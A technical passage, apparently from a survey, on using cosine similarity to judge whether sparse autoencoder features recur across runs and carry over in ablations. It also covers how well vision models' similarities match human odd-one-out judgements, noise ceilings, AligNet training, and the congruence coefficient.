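Two further experiments suggest that a feature's recurrence reflects something about the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features from the reconstruction degraded it far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable features because those are active less often. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. Recurrence is therefore stronger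 evidence than a convincing description that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

### When a low cosine means a different basis

A feature can fail to recur in another SAE even though that SAE represents the same part of the activation space. Suppose three features in SAE A have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and three in SAE B have (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets consist of perpendicular unit vectors and span the same three-dimensional space. Yet the cosine between any direction in A and any direction in B is either 0.67 or −0.33, so a threshold of 0.7 finds no matches. An SAE's feature activations can't be negative, so it would need extra directions to reach every point in that space, but many different sets would still work.

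Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the instability in GPT-2 is of this kind. They found that the leading directions spanned by one run's unstable features accounted for the unstable features of another run almost as well as for those of the first, even though the individual features rarely matched.

A synthetic test showed that SAEs trained with different seeds can recover the same plane but different features within it. The data contained 80 features pointing in unrelated directions in a 32-dimensional space and 20 features confined to a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared across seeds only about 25% of the time.

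The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear because the shared region is large. The unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's width, compared with 80% for stable features. Even a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside a random subspace of that size. The close agreement between runs is stronger evidence than the low dimension. But Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that every unstable feature arises this way.

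Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that features in crowded regions are more likely to recur across training runs. This is the opposite of what one might expect if freedom to choose a basis causes instability, since an SAE could arrange crowded features in many ways. They measured crowding as a feature's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Across three runs on Pythia 70M, a randomly chosen stable feature was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one 82% of the time. Activation frequency ranked such pairs correctly 61% of the time, and a combination of six statistics from a single run did so 87% of the time.

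Lim and colleagues showed in two tests that the matches for crowded features were real counterparts, not just neighbours that passed the threshold because a crowded region offers many candidate directions. They first rotated one SAE's directions at random, which preserves the crowding but destroys any real correspondence. No pair then reached 0.7, and crowding no longer predicted which features had the closest partners. They also compared when matched features were active. The activations of a stable feature and its match had a median correlation of 0.90, while for the second-best match it was at most 0.03.

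Lim and colleagues' finding is compatible with the shared-region account of Gerasimov and colleagues, because Lim and colleagues checked the activations of features that recurred, while the account concerns features that don't. The crowding effect may occur because important concepts get several features in every run, whereas isolated features more often arise by chance from the starting weights.

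Lim and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues each gave all their runs the same data in the same order. Runs that also differed in data order would probably agree less.

### Removing a feature and its match

Researchers often edit a model by removing a feature, so a practical test of a match is whether removing the matched feature has the same effect. Li ran this test on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026). Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, sampled 128 features from each SAE and found their Hungarian matches in the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

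For each pair, Li subtracted the first feature's contribution from every token at the chosen layer, ran the rest of the model and recorded the change in its output. Li then did the same with the matched feature. The output error is the squared difference between the two changes, divided by the squared size of the first change. A pair passed if this error was at most 0.25, meaning the difference was at most half as large as the first change.

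| Setting | Pairs that passed | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Of these, pairs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 208 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 281 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 226 |

Every pair that passed had decoder and encoder cosines both above 0.7, but many pairs above 0.7 failed, including 41% of those at DINOv2 layer 6. The usual threshold therefore includes many pairs whose members aren't interchangeable. When Li shuffled the matches among trained features, none of the 4,608 shuffled pairs passed, so the pairs that did pass reflect a real correspondence.

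A short calculation explains why 0.7 is too low for this purpose. Let zₜ be the first feature's activation on token t and d its decoder direction, and let z′ₜ and d′ be the same for its match. At the edited layer, before the rest of the model runs, the relative squared difference between what the two features add is

layer error = Σ ‖z′ₜd′ − zₜd‖² / Σ ‖zₜd‖²

where the sums run over all tokens. Both directions have length 1, so the numerator expands to

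Σ z′ₜ² + Σ zₜ² − 2(d · d′) Σ zₜz′ₜ

Dividing by Σ zₜ² gives Li's formula:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activations across tokens, and r is the size of the matched feature's activations relative to the first feature's. The error is zero only if all three equal 1, so a decoder cosine of 1 does not guarantee zero error.

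The formula can also be written as (r − cρ)² + 1 − (cρ)². The first square is never negative, so the error is at least 1 − (cρ)², whatever r is. An error of at most 0.25 therefore requires (cρ)² ≥ 0.75, or

cρ ≥ 0.87

Since ρ can't exceed 1, the decoder cosine must be at least 0.87. A match with a cosine of 0.7 has a layer error of at least 0.51, even if the two features are active on exactly the same tokens. If their activations are also equally strong, the error is 0.60.

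Allowing a layer error of 0.5 lowers the required value of cρ to 0.71, while allowing only 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At DINOv2 layer 6, 16% of pairs passed with an output error tolerance of 0.5, and 7.5% passed with a tolerance of 0.1.

The layer error also only approximates the output error, because later layers can shrink or enlarge a difference. One pair at DINOv2 layer 6 had a layer error of 0.33 on a new set of images but passed with an output error of 0.24. Another, at layer 11, had a layer error of only 0.18 but failed with an output error of 0.45. Still, predicting that a pair would pass if its layer error was at most 0.25 was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

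Cosines did nearly as well once the thresholds were strict enough. In a separate setting, Li fitted a rule that requires a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71. The rule misclassified 57 to 86 pairs (2% to 3%) in each of the three test settings, mostly by rejecting pairs that passed. At DINOv2 layer 6, only 4 of the 255 pairs it accepted failed. For deciding whether an edit will carry over to another SAE, the main fault of the usual practice is therefore its low threshold rather than its use of cosines.

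The encoder cosine matters because it carries information about when a feature is active. Li showed this by altering copies of each SAE, keeping every decoder direction but moving the encoder vectors to other features. All 640 matched pairs had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none passed.

Li's results also limit what the shared-region account can explain. If a feature without a close match were a mixture of features in the other SAE, removing that mixture should have the same effect as removing the feature. Li approximated each original feature's contribution with the best-fitting weighted sum of all the features in the other SAE. Each setting had 544 to 2,048 pairs that didn't have both cosines above 0.7, and at most 11 of their mixtures passed. Two SAEs may cover the same region with directions that are active on different tokens, in which case no fixed mixture can reproduce the original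 feature. Li studied image models and SAEs with an L1 penalty, so the result may not carry over to the TopK SAEs on GPT-2.

### Training changes that raise consistency

Consistency between runs is meaningful only if the runs could have ended up different. Archetypal SAEs, a method meant to make features more reproducible, build every decoder direction from a fixed set of cluster centres. Brzozowski and Chung found that the runs in the original comparison had identical decoder directions before training began. An ordinary TopK SAE given the same starting directions had an average cosine between runs of 0.89 after Hungarian matching on Pythia 160M, compared with 0.83 for the archetypal SAE and 0.80 for an ordinary SAE with random starts. When the archetypal runs started from different decoder directions, they converged about half as fast as ordinary ones.

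A shared start may also affect a result in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), which compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on the language model Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that met the strict 0.7 rule rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference SAE's at the smaller data sizes, so good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found reproducible features.

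At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner for 67% of features, although the average decoder cosine was only 0.45. This agreement is weak evidence that matched features share a meaning. In one pair with moderate cosines, one feature responded to words about cancer, diseases and medical research, while the other responded to mathematical expressions and code. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list have the same feature number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights. The runs probably started from the same weights, and remaining traces of those weights could explain why the two matchings agreed so often at low cosines.

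*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) changes the training method by requiring the dot product of each feature's encoder vector *e* and decoder direction *d* to equal 1. If a representation equals *a* times *d*, the encoder should give an activation of *a*. Without biases, it gives *a*(*e* · *d*), which is correct only when *e* · *d* = 1. Standard training doesn't constrain this product, and many features end up with values near 0. Holding it at 1 made runs with different seeds more alike, improved reconstruction and nearly eliminated dead features, without adding any settings to tune.

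In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) remove the encoder. For each input, their method searches for the sparse activations that best reconstruct it with the current directions, then updates the directions. This takes more computation than a single pass through an encoder. Across two vision models and two language models, the method raised agreement between runs by 17.6% for directions and 35.9% for activations, relative to the average of six existing types of SAE.

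Their experiments on synthetic data show why the activations had more room to improve. In one setting with 3,072 known features, a ReLU SAE learned directions with an average cosine of 0.98 to the true ones, but its activations correlated at only 0.83 with the true activations. Keeping the directions and optimising the activations for each input raised that correlation to 0.98. In Li's terms, an SAE with an inaccurate encoder can have a c near 1 but a noticeably lower ρ. Across the synthetic settings, SAEs whose runs agreed better also tended to recover the true features better, and for directions the correlation between agreement and recovery was 0.90. This supports using consistency as a sign of correctness, although separate runs can still produce the same error.

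A simpler change is to penalise large weights. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on squared weights to TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M. Among features that survived training, the share that met the strict rule across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in the setting they examined most closely, only 1,699 of 16,384 features survived, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from reducing the SAE to a more suitable size. They didn't train an unpenalised SAE with the same number of features, which would have tested that explanation.

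Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from many runs and used the most reproducible ones as the starting directions of a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE of the same size, and its features were more stable. The drawback is that several other SAEs have to be trained first.

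## Comparing human similarity judgements with a model's cosines

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a person provides no vectors to compare, so researchers run experiments in which people choose between pictures, rate them or arrange them, and infer from this behaviour which things people find alike. They then compute the cosines between the model's own vectors and check whether these cosines predict the human judgements.

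### What people can report

In a rating task, participants give each pair of items a number for how similar they are. In a multi-arrangement task, they move pictures around a screen until the distances reflect the similarities. In an odd-one-out task, they see three pictures and pick the one least like the other two. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) points out two advantages of the odd-one-out task over ratings. Participants don't all have to use a scale in the same way, and they only have to judge which pair is closest, not how similar the items are.

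Some psychologists have doubted that any geometric measure can capture these judgements. As *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts, Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human similarity is asymmetric and depends on context. A cosine is symmetric, and for any two pictures it stays the same whatever else is on the screen. Robert Nosofsky replied in 1986 that geometric similarity predicts people's judgements very well if the weight on each dimension depends on the context.

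The odd-one-out task avoids the problem of asymmetry, because nobody has to say whether A is like B or B is like A, but context still matters. Suppose people pair A with B when shown A, B and C, pair A with C when shown A, C and D, and pair A with D when shown A, B and D. No fixed set of cosines can reproduce all three answers, because the cosine for A–B would have to be higher than for A–C, A–C higher than A–D, and A–D higher than A–B.

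### The odd-one-out task on the THINGS images

The largest odd-one-out dataset uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of nameable object. Martin Hebart and colleagues showed online participants random sets of three objects and asked them to pick the odd one out. Their 2020 study had 1.46 million answers from 5,301 people, and the dataset now has about 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people. The objects form about 1.06 billion triplets, so the current dataset covers less than half a percent of them.

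To get a model's answer, the researcher computes the cosine for each of the three pairs of pictures in a triplet. The picture left out of the pair with the highest cosine is the model's odd one out. If the cosines are 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.3 for cat and candelabra, and 0.2 for dog and candelabra, the odd one out is the candelabra. The model's score is the share of triplets on which its odd one out matches the participant's. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) applies this rule to 162 vision models.

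This rule uses only the order of the three cosines, so values of 0.31, 0.30 and 0.29 would give the same pick. Researchers who want probabilities put the cosines through a softmax:

p(candelabra) = e^0.8 / (e^0.8 + e^0.3 + e^0.2) = 0.46

Dividing the cosines by a constant called the temperature changes the probability of the most likely option, but not which option is most likely. With a temperature of 0.1, that probability rises from 0.46 to 0.99.

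The researcher doesn't need to fit a map between the person and the model, since all three cosines come from the model's own space. But the odd one out still depends on how that space is scaled. Suppose the first coordinate separates animals from vehicles and the second gives size, with a mouse at (1, −2), an elephant at (1, 2) and a truck at (−1, 2). The cosine is 0.6 for elephant and truck, −0.6 for mouse and elephant, and −1 for mouse and truck, so the mouse is the odd one out. If the first coordinate is four times as large, the cosine becomes −0.6 for elephant and truck and 0.6 for mouse and elephant. The odd one out is then the truck, which many people would also choose.

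### Chance, noise ceilings and attenuation

A model that guesses at random is right one third of the time. Models that answer in words can do slightly better without looking at the pictures. In one object test in *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), always naming the same position was right 39% of the time, because the correct answers weren't evenly spread over the positions. Picks based on cosines don't depend on the order of the pictures, so one third is the right baseline for them.

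The highest possible score is well below 100% because people disagree. Nearly everyone would leave out the candelabra when the other pictures show a cat and a dog, but a knife, a table and a candelabra have no obvious odd one out. If 60% of people pick the same picture in a triplet, no prediction can match more than 60% of the answers. The noise ceiling is the average of this limit over many triplets. Hebart and colleagues collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and estimated the ceiling at 67.22%, plus or minus about one percentage point. A model that scores 50% is therefore about halfway from chance (33.3%) to the best possible score, since (50 − 33.3) / (67.2 − 33.3) = 0.49.

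This ceiling applies when each answer comes from one person. If researchers score a model against the majority's choice, it can in principle reach 100%, even on triplets where only 60% of people made that choice. A model can therefore match the majority more often than individual people do.

Ratings and similarity tables usually lead to a correlation instead of a percentage, and noise lowers a correlation too. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that would recur if researchers repeated the experiment with new noise. Noise that is unrelated to the model's scores doesn't change how the human scores vary with them on average, but it spreads the human scores out. The correlation divides by that spread, so it shrinks. Charles Spearman worked out the size of this effect, called attenuation, in 1904:

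observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Suppose the true correlation between human ratings and a model's cosines is 0.8. A model without random components gives the same cosines every time, so its reliability is 1. If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.5 × 1) = 0.57. Even if the true correlation were 1, the observed correlation would be only √0.5 = 0.71.

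Researchers can reverse the calculation by dividing the observed correlation by 0.71, but the result's accuracy depends on the estimate of reliability. If they wrongly put the reliability at 0.3, they would get 0.57/√0.3 = 1.04, which is impossible for a correlation. They often estimate reliability by splitting the participants into two halves and correlating the halves' judgements. This figure describes half the data, so the reliability of the full data is higher. If the halves correlate at 0.33, the standard correction gives 0.5 for the full set.

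Attenuation can't explain every gap between people and models. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and vision models tell apart eleven four-sided shapes, from squares to irregular ones. Results from the two halves of the participants correlated at 0.99, while the best models correlated with people at close to 0.9. Noise in the human data would lower that correlation by less than 0.01, so the rest of the gap is a real difference. The models still matched people much better than an earlier account of human perception based on geometric properties such as right angles and parallel sides, which reached 0.68.

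Pajot and colleagues used Euclidean distances for their main results and found the same pattern with cosines. They also reported each network's score at its best layer, which somewhat inflates every score.

### What model size, data and training objective did to agreement

Muttenthaler and colleagues ran the odd-one-out test on a large set of pretrained vision models and asked what made some of them agree with people more than others. These are some of their results, with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, for comparison:

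| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Odd-one-out, raw cosines | Odd-one-out, after a fitted map |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, an early classifier | 56.5% | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.9% | 50.9% | 56.0% |
| ResNet-50, classes scored by cosine | 77.9% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR (no labels) | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV (no labels) | 74.9% | 42.3% | 51.8% |
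| CLIP ViT-L/14, images with captions | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ViT-G/14, about 3 billion labelled images | 89.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |

Across all the models, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people was only 0.10. The task format doesn't explain this weak correlation, because when Muttenthaler and colleagues built similar triplets in which a category label fixed the correct answer, performance on them had a correlation of 0.70 with ImageNet accuracy. The number of parameters had no visible effect on agreement with people, and neither did the architecture when the training objective stayed the same.

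The training objective mattered much more. All four ResNet-50s in the table share an architecture and training images, but their raw scores differ by more than ten points. Of the objectives for training a ResNet-50 with labels, the one that scores classes by cosine did best. This fits the earlier argument that cosines are most meaningful in models trained to use them. Among models trained without labels, those that learned to tell different images apart, such as SimCLR, did better than those that only learned to match two versions of the same image, such as SwAV.

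Raw cosines show the benefit of larger and more varied training data less clearly. CLIP ViT-L/14 scored below AlexNet, although it classifies images far better. Its advantage appeared only after Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear map to the human choices.

The map multiplies every image vector by the same matrix W. W can rescale coordinates, as in the earlier example that made the animal–vehicle coordinate four times as large, and it can also mix them. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the participants' choices, and a penalty keeps the entries of W small. The model compares the mapped vectors by dot product, so W can also change how much each image vector's length matters.

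An unrestricted map can fit anything if there are few enough items, so Muttenthaler and colleagues divided the objects into two groups, fitted W on triplets from one group and tested it on triplets from the other. They discarded every triplet that mixed the groups, which left about 433,000 triplets for fitting and 54,000 for testing.

The map raised CLIP's score by 14 points and AlexNet's by three. It also improved agreement on two multi-arrangement datasets from other laboratories that were not used to fit it. This is good evidence that the map captured something general about human similarity judgements, not only the habits of people doing the THINGS task.

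After fitting, the models trained on images with captions and the largest classifier all scored between 60% and 61.5%. Their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues suspected that more data alone would not close the remaining gap. VICE, a method that learns coordinates for each object directly from the human choices, reached about 64%. It doesn't process images, so it can't predict judgements about new ones. But its fixed coordinates come within about three points of the ceiling, so context accounts for only a small part of the errors on THINGS.

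Pajot and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about model size using newer networks with up to 7 billion parameters. Training set size was by far the best predictor of agreement about four-sided shapes, and the number of parameters had no measurable effect. Larger models tend to have larger training sets, so the two are hard to separate completely.

### Training models on human judgements

A linear map can only rearrange what a model already represents. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues changed the models themselves. They observed that vision models are fairly good at fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, but poor at broad ones. One standard classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits that shared their colours, textures or backgrounds.

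Human judgements are expensive to collect, so the method, called AligNet, uses a model to produce more of them:

1. Fit a linear map with a constant shift from one large vision model to the THINGS judgements. This model becomes the teacher. The fit uses VICE's estimate of how people would divide over the three pictures, so the teacher also learns which triplets are ambiguous. A penalty keeps the map close to a uniform rescaling, which protects the fine distinctions the model already makes.
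2. Sort the ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters using the teacher's vectors. Build 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another.
3. Let the teacher give a probability to each possible answer for every triplet.
4. Train other vision models, the students, until their own probabilities match the teacher's.

The teacher scored 61.7% on THINGS, where Muttenthaler and colleagues put the ceiling at 66.67%. The students improved by 21% to 74% relative to their original scores.

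Gains on THINGS are what one would expect from a teacher that learned from THINGS. A better test is Levels, a new set of human odd-one-out judgements that separates broad distinctions from fine ones:

| Triplets | Before AligNet | After AligNet | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Items within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundaries between categories | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

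The largest gains came on the broad distinctions, as Muttenthaler and colleagues had predicted. The student models scored above the level of human agreement there, which was possible because their target was the majority's choice, and a model can match that more often than people agree with each other.

The students' uncertainty about triplets also became more like people's. For broad distinctions, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer was between −0.01 and 0.18 before alignment and between 0.48 and 0.51 after. AligNet also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons where models learned new categories from one labelled image per category. On a set of photographs that models often misclassify, it raised accuracy by up to 9.5 points.

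AligNet compares images by dot product throughout, so these results concern similarity in general more than cosines specifically. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not account for context, that people and cultures may differ systematically, and that human judgement has flaws that might be better left out of a technical system.

### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

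Researchers often infer that the model that best predicts human choices after a linear map is the one that represents objects most like people do. Avitan and Golan (2025) tested this inference in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, using cases where they knew the right answer.

The researchers fitted each of 20 vision models to the THINGS judgements, then used one fitted model to simulate human answers to random triplets. They added enough randomness to match the disagreement between people, using their own estimate of 67.8% for the ceiling. Next, they went back to the original vectors of all 20 models, including the one that had produced the answers, and fitted a new map for each model to the simulated answers. If the method works, the model that produced the answers should predict new ones best.

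It often didn't. With 20 models, guessing would identify the right one 5% of the time:

| Simulated answers used for fitting | How often the right model won |
|---|---|
| Thousands | Under 20% |
| 100,000 | Under 50% |
| 4.2 million | Under 80% |

This problem differs from the overfitting described earlier, because Avitan and Golan tested every map on images that weren't used to fit it. The wrong models scored best because they predicted well on those new images. Differences in width weren't the cause either, since reducing every model to its 500 leading directions, which gave all the maps the same number of parameters, didn't help.

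The errors favoured particular models. A version of CLIP often predicted the answers best when another model had produced them. Four of the 20 models ranked worse than second, on average, at predicting their own answers. Models were worst at predicting their own answers when the map to human judgements had greatly changed the distances between their images, probably because such a model has to relearn a large change from noisy answers, while a competitor whose original vectors were already more human-like has less to learn. Models whose fitted vectors spread over many directions were also harder to identify.

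Identifying the type of training (with labels, without labels, or with captions) was not much easier. In a larger set of 30 models, the best-scoring model had the right type only 73.7% of the time, even with 4.2 million answers.

Using raw cosines or a simpler map makes the models easier to tell apart but worse at predicting human choices. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing images on which the models disagree, building models that need less adjustment, and restricting flexible maps (for example, by what is known about differences between individual people) rather than abandoning them. They also note that their test is lenient, because in real experiments the true model, the human mind, is never among the candidates. The exact rates depend on which models compete, and the simulations covered only this behavioural task.

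Small differences between fitted models therefore mean very little. In the 2022 results, BASIC-L, a model trained on images with captions, reached 61.24% and the largest classifier reached 61.18%, a gap too small to call either more human-like. The evidence for an effect of the training objective is stronger, because that effect also appears in the raw cosines. The objection applies more to the advantage of training on images with captions, which appeared consistently only after fitting. It largely doesn't affect AligNet, because the claim there is that training changed the students' behaviour, and the students did better on judgements they had never seen.

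### Does agreement with people make features easier to interpret?

Some researchers hope that models which judge similarity as people do will also have features that people can understand. Colin, Oliver and Serre tested this on six vision transformers in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (2026). They trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's last layer and used example images and heatmaps to show 228 participants what individual features responded to. The participants then had to click where the feature appeared in a new image, and a feature counted as interpretable if they could find it.

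Colin and colleagues compared these interpretability scores with how closely each model matched human similarity judgements, using NIGHTS for images that differ only slightly and THINGS for coarse similarity. Interpretability correlated with coarse agreement (r = 0.84, p = 0.04) but not significantly with fine agreement (r = −0.41, p = 0.42). For example, the classifier ViT-B had the most interpretable features, at 86%, and a coarse score of 50.6%. DINOv2 had the least interpretable features, at 71%, and a coarse score of 41.9%, although it matched human judgements of fine similarity better than ViT-B did.

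Colin and colleagues suggest that fine agreement is already too high in every model to explain the differences between them. All six scored between 83.5% and 87.8%. On this view, the models still differ in whether they group objects by meaning as people do, which is also what AligNet improved most.

Six models are too few to settle this. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the fine correlation is −0.92 to 0.60, so the data don't rule out a fairly strong positive relationship. For the coarse correlation, it is 0.09 to 0.98. Colin and colleagues also tested a third predictor, ImageNet accuracy, and a p-value of 0.04 would not be significant after a standard correction for three tests. The models also differ in their training data and objectives, and either difference could affect both coarse agreement and interpretability. Measuring the same model before and after AligNet training would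 be a more direct test.

### Comparing what people and models write

Researchers can also use cosines to compare people's written answers with a model's. They give both the same questions, turn each answer into a vector with a sentence encoder, and take the cosine between the vectors. This cosine measures the similarity between the encoder's representations of the two answers, not the answering model's internal representations.

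In *Robusto-2*, Cespedes, Chincha and colleagues (2026) used this method to study how people and models understand traffic. They showed 20 short dashcam clips from Lima and New York to ten drivers from each city and ten vision-language models, which take images or video and answer in text. Each respondent answered 20 questions about every clip, such as why the car was braking or what would have caused a crash.

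Cespedes and colleagues warn that the cosine between two answers partly measures wording. Two respondents who agree can score low because they phrase the same point differently. Even when a model answered the same question about the same clip 20 times, its answers had an average cosine of 0.81 with one another, compared with 0.64 between different models. A cosine of 1 is therefore not a realistic target for two respondents who agree. The groups also differed in style, with the models averaging 25 words per answer on the reasoning questions, the Lima drivers 13 and the New York drivers seven.

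One of the two proposed remedies is representational similarity analysis (RSA). It builds a table of the similarities among each respondent's own answers, then compares these tables across respondents, so two people with different vocabularies can still match. This helps with consistent differences in style, but the similarities still come from the same encoder. Answers to the same question also tend to share words even when different people write them, so some of the agreement between tables may only reflect which question each answer belongs to.

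RSA allows a comparison between the models' agreement with people and a human noise ceiling. On ratings and reasoning questions, the models' agreement fell below the lower estimate of that ceiling, so disagreement among people can't explain the gap. On questions about what might have happened, the models scored above the ceiling, which was low because people disagreed strongly with one another.

The other remedy is to have a language model judge the answers. The judge first decides whether two answers address the same thing, then rates their agreement from −2 to 2. The judge was itself biased. It belonged to the Qwen family, as did two of the ten models under test, and when Cespedes and colleagues left those two out, average agreement between people and models fell from 0.218 to −0.004. Answer length had almost no effect on the judge's ratings, but on 73 pairs that a person had also labelled,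 they matched the person's only moderately well. Cespedes and colleagues therefore have more confidence in the finding that people and models differ than in the finding that they partly agree.

All these methods measure whether two respondents answer alike, so two models that make the same mistake score as highly as two that are both right. Cespedes and colleagues chose not to mark answers as right or wrong, because most of their questions have no answer key. For the few that do, such as how many pedestrians are in the scene, they propose measuring accuracy separately.

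## Comparing dimensions found in people with dimensions found in models

A person may group a strawberry with a tomato because both are food, while a vision model may group them because both are red. An odd-one-out score counts this as agreement. Researchers find such differences by breaking each system's judgements into dimensions, such as "food-related" or "red", and comparing them one at a time.

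### The objects as axes

A dimension assigns a number to every object. Suppose a dimension found in people gives apple, bread, hammer and dog the values (0.9, 0.8, 0, 0.1), and a dimension found in a model gives them (0.7, 0.9, 0.1, 0). Both lists put the objects in the same order, so the objects serve as shared axes. The cosine between the two lists is 0.98.

Each dimension is a column of the n × d grid, so the comparison needs no fitted map between the systems, and they can have different numbers of dimensions. But the result depends on which objects are included. A food dimension can't appear if the list has no food, and if most of the objects are animals, they get most of the weight.

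### The congruence coefficient

Psychologists have compared dimensions in this way since the 1940s. Factor analysis reduces the answers to a questionnaire to a few underlying factors, such as extraversion. Each question has a loading on each factor, which measures how strongly the answers to that question go with the factor. To check whether two groups of people have the same factor, psychologists compare its loadings on the same questions. Cyril Burt introduced a measure for this in 1948, and Ledyard Tucker's work in 1951 made it popular as the congruence coefficient:

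φ(x, y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² × Σ yᵢ²)

Tucker's congruence coefficient is the cosine between two factors, each treated as a vector with one coordinate per question. By convention, two factors are considered fairly similar if the value is from 0.85 to 0.94, and equal if it is 0.95 or more. *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* (Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues, 2020) traces these cut-offs to a 2006 study that compared coefficients with experts' opinions about which factors were alike.

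Cut-offs make decisions easy, and these are at least based on expert judgement. Significance tests work poorly as a substitute because values below 0.80 are often significant even when the factors are known to differ. But other researchers have proposed different cut-offs, from 0.80 to 0.95, and correct matches can score even lower. Lovik and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets from a personality survey of 7,533 people and ran a factor analysis on each, expecting the same five factors every time. Correct matches between subsets had coefficients from 0.47 to almost 1, and many were below 0.80.

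The coefficient is also too high when most loadings have the same sign. In an example from 1964, a list of positive numbers had a coefficient of at least 0.67 with every reordering of itself. Lovik and colleagues suggest replacing each product xᵢyᵢ with its absolute value, which helps when one analysis has reversed the scoring of some questions. The replacement doesn't change the coefficient for lists without negative numbers, and the dimensions that researchers derive from people and models usually have no negative values.

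### Why unrelated dimensions can have a high cosine

Suppose two unrelated dimensions have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each averages 0.5, so the product of their values averages 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The squared values of each dimension average 1/3, so the cosine is about 0.25 / (1/3) = 0.75. The Pearson correlation, which first subtracts each dimension's average, is about 0.

More generally, let c₀ be the cosine that two dimensions would have if they were unrelated. If both have the same average and the same spread, their cosine is

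cos = c₀ + (1 − c₀) r

where r is their correlation. The baseline c₀ falls when dimensions are sparse, meaning that most objects have a value of zero. If the values above zero are still spread evenly up to 1, the numbers are:

| Objects with a value above zero | Cosine if unrelated | Cosine at r = 0.4 | Cosine at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
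| 10% | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.82 |

In the first row, a correlation of 0.4 is enough for "fairly similar" and 0.8 for "equal". In the last row, the same correlations fall short of both cut-offs. Researchers should therefore check how sparse non-negative dimensions are before applying the customary cut-offs to them.

One remedy is to use correlations, and another is to measure the chance baseline, as *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* does. The paper derives 50 non-negative dimensions from each of its 162 vision models, pairs them one to one between models and scores each pair by its squared cosine. It then shuffles the images in one model to measure each dimension's chance score, and corrects for it. After the correction, a dimension's average score across the other models ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. For repeated runs on the same model, the typical score was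 0.84.

### Deriving sparse dimensions from choices

People's dimensions have to come from their behaviour. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) introduced a method called SPoSE, which derives them from odd-one-out choices. It gives each object a vector x of non-negative numbers, one per dimension. For a triplet of objects i, j and k, the predicted probability that a person will pair i with j, leaving out k, is

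p(i with j) = e^(xᵢ·xⱼ) / (e^(xᵢ·xⱼ) + e^(xᵢ·xₖ) + e^(xⱼ·xₖ))

For example, suppose the first dimension is "animal" and the second is "tool", with cat and dog both at (1.5, 0) and hammer at (0, 2). The dot product is 2.25 for cat and dog and 0 for the other two pairs, so hammer is the odd one out with 83% probability.

Training starts from random vectors and adjusts them to make the participants' choices more probable. A penalty on the sum of the values pushes most of them to zero. The penalty and the ban on negative values also help determine the axes, because without them, rotating the object vectors would give different dimensions with the same predictions.

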